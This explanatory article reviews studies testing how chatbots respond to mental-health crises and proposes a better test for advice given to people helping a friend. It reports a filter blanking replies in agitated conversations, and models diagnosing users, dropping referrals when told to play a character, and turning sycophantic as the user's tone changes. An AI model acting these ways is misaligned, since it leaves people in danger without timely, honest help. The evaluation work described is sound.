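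Some failures came from a filter rather than the model's judgement. Claude Fable 5 returned a blank reply in 7.5% of attempts. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% in those about planning suicide. The newer Fable 5.1 left 1.7% blank. Rein and colleagues didn't test helpers, but a student describing a paranoid flatmate, or a man describing blows heard through a wall, might set off a similar filter, which would delay them.

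Rein and colleagues cite independent work, using different conversations and scoring, that also found models better at recognising a crisis than at acting on it. GeekWire reports that mPACT, a set of tests by the Seattle company Mpathic, similarly found that leading models generally avoided harm and often noticed distress but fell short of what a clinician would consider adequate. Mpathic sells this kind of testing to AI companies, so it has an interest in finding room for improvement. In a 2025 study with simulated teenagers, general chatbots failed to refer the user to resources such as helplines in about 25% of conversations, and companion chatbots did worse, according to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*.

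### Long replies and late phone numbers

Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used the mental health first aid guidelines to decide what to measure in *Please Reach Out*. They wrote 840 short first-person messages about 42 symptoms of depression and anxiety, each at four levels of severity, and sent them to eight models. The models referred users to help far more often when a message described a mild symptom than when it described none. Only some models did so even more often when the symptom was severe.

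Nearly every reply to a message that hinted at suicide included a referral, but the type varied by model. GPT-5 Mini always gave a helpline and rarely suggested a mental health professional, while Llama and Qwen suggested professionals more often than helplines. A helpline is more useful to someone who has to help that night, because a therapist won't have a late-night appointment.

The replies averaged 358 words, and the models that gave a helpline put it about two-thirds of the way through. Gemma-3-12B wrote an average of 885 words before the first helpline number, so a frightened person who needs it may never reach it.

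The models also diagnosed users in 23.5% of the replies that a team member checked, ranging from 7.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 45.2% for Gemma. First aiders are told not to diagnose people. A model that diagnoses a user from one sentence may be just as likely to diagnose the student's flatmate, though the researchers didn't test that.

Earlier messages also affected the replies. When the user had first described coping reasonably well with ordinary life, six of the eight models made fewer referrals. When the researchers told the models to play a fictional character, most cut their referrals by more than half. A helper may also ask for advice partway through a chat about something else, so a test should include such chats. Benson and colleagues caution that more referrals don't always make a better reply, and they don't claim to have measured whether models comply with the guidelines.

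### Indirect signals

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal et al., 2025) used an AI judge to rate five models' replies to 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets, on a scale from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 rarely gave harmful replies, while GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast gave them markedly more often. All five relied heavily on stock replies and handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly, which is worrying for Maya because she has only an ambiguous sign to go on.

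Their scoring system would also fit Maya's message poorly. Its six categories of crisis, such as suicidal thoughts and panic, all describe the user's own state. Maya fits none of them, so a judge following the definitions could label her message "no crisis". Under that label, a reply gets full marks for being relevant and clear without assuming a crisis, so a relaxed answer about supporting friends might score 5 out of 5.

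Signs of risk can also make a model less likely to invite further conversation. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 therapists and trainees played fictional clients who revealed one risk factor per message, such as hopelessness or a past attempt. They marked whether each reply recognised the risk, showed concern, suggested help and invited the client to keep talking. The model, OLMo-2-32b, gave fewer of these invitations as the conversation went on.

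Each new message added a risk factor, so the study can't separate the effect of growing risk from that of a longer conversation. It also covered just one model. But a helper's chat may develop the same way, with Maya mentioning the lost job, then an old suicide attempt, then the unanswered calls. If the model starts closing the conversation at that point, she loses its advice when the situation looks most serious.

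VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) lets the conversation develop more freely. As Rein and colleagues describe it, clinicians design fictional people with different levels of suicide risk, one AI plays them in conversation with a chatbot, and another grades the chatbot on five aspects of safety. The code is open, so researchers could adapt it to simulate a worried friend and grade the chatbot on new criteria.

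### How current the results are

| Test | Models |
|---|---|
| RAND, reported by PsyPost | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini |
| Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano, Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4 Fast |
| Judd and colleagues | OLMo-2-32b |
| Fonseca and colleagues | GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium, DeepSeek V3.2 |
| Benson and colleagues | GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and six small open models |
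| Rein and colleagues | 25 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer flagship models than any in the table. Only Rein and colleagues tested models close to the current ones, and three of the models they tested had gone offline before the follow-up experiment. Benson and colleagues published in November 2026, but they tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models in March and chose small ones. Their figures don't reliably show what Maya would get from a leading chatbot today.

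The gap between recognising a crisis and acting on it appeared across many of the recent models, so it is more likely to have lasted than individual mistakes, such as an old hotline number, which are easy to fix.

### What a better test would contain

A proper test of coaching would need cases in which the helper knows more than she first types. In Maya's case, the opening message would mention Daniel's text and his silence. If the model asked, she could add that he attempted suicide two years ago and that his brother has a key. She would have to ring him to find out whether he answers, and neither she nor the model would know whether he was hurt.

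The researchers could then write several endings for the same opening. In one, Daniel is asleep, in another he is injured, and in a third he is packing for a trip. They should give the model's first reply the same score in all three, because the model had the same information each time and scoring it by the ending would reward luck.

They should also change one detail at a time. If Maya says that Daniel's brother once attacked him, the model should stop suggesting the brother. If only her tone changes, from "I'm terrified" to "he's being dramatic", the model's advice about calling for help should stay the same, and a model that stops recommending an ambulance is being sycophantic.

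In a test, the user's messages also have to depend on the model's replies. *DistressBench* fixed them in advance, and nearly all its longer conversations had exactly three. A simulated helper could report that nobody answered, misunderstand a step, or follow only the first instruction. Some cases should need no emergency call, so that a model can't get full marks by always recommending an ambulance. Others should involve a user who is lying, such as a man trying to find his ex-girlfriend.

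Each reply needs separate safety scores for the helper and for the absent person. Suppose a model tells the man in the flat to knock on his neighbours' door. If the scores were averaged, high marks for warmth and for concern about the woman could hide the danger to him. A reply that sends someone into a violent home should fail outright.

Replies shouldn't score higher just because they contain more. In *DistressBench*, longer replies tended to score higher, and the top model wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model. When Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, the top model fell from first to seventh. They think this adjustment may be too harsh, since useful content takes space. A test of advice for helpers could count the words before the first safe action and check whether someone can repeat the steps after one reading.

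Clinicians should write and apply the criteria together with people who have been suicidal, people who have helped someone, and survivors of partner violence. They should answer specific questions, such as "Does the reply tell her to ring him before anything else?", which will get more consistent answers than "Is this good advice?" The clinicians in Rein and colleagues' study agreed fairly well on whether a reply had met a given criterion (a kappa of 0.64), but their agreement was close to chance on whether it was safe (0.03) and whether they would send it (0.05). Where the groups still disagree, the researchers should publish each group's ratings, because an average would hide which group's view was outweighed.

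All of this would still measure only what the model writes. The most important thing to measure is what helpers do next, and simulated helpers can't show that. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients didn't predict how well real people would do when using a model.

Researchers could recruit volunteers, describe Maya's situation to them, give them a phone, and have a trained actor play Daniel. One group would consult a model, another would get a crisis line's number, and a third would get a short card of fixed advice. If the card worked as well as the model, there would be little reason to prefer a long chat. The researchers would time the first call and record whether the volunteer asked about suicide, told anyone else, or did anything dangerous. The actor could report whether he felt heard or pressured.

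Such a trial needn't be huge. If half of the people with the card ask directly about suicide, researchers would need about 170 people in each of those two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65% among those using the model. They should warn volunteers about the subject, let them stop at any time, and check on them afterwards, because even a staged call could upset someone who has lost a friend to suicide.

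The actor can't show whether a real Daniel would be alive and glad of the call a month later. A company could ask real helpers, once the emergency was over, to answer a few questions about what they did. Helpers whose friends were safe would probably be overrepresented among those who agreed. The company also couldn't collect details about the friends without the friends' consent, so it would learn more about what the helpers did than about what happened to the friends.

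The company might replace the model before researchers finish a trial with people. They could run the written cases on every new version and repeat the trial when the model's advice changes substantially.
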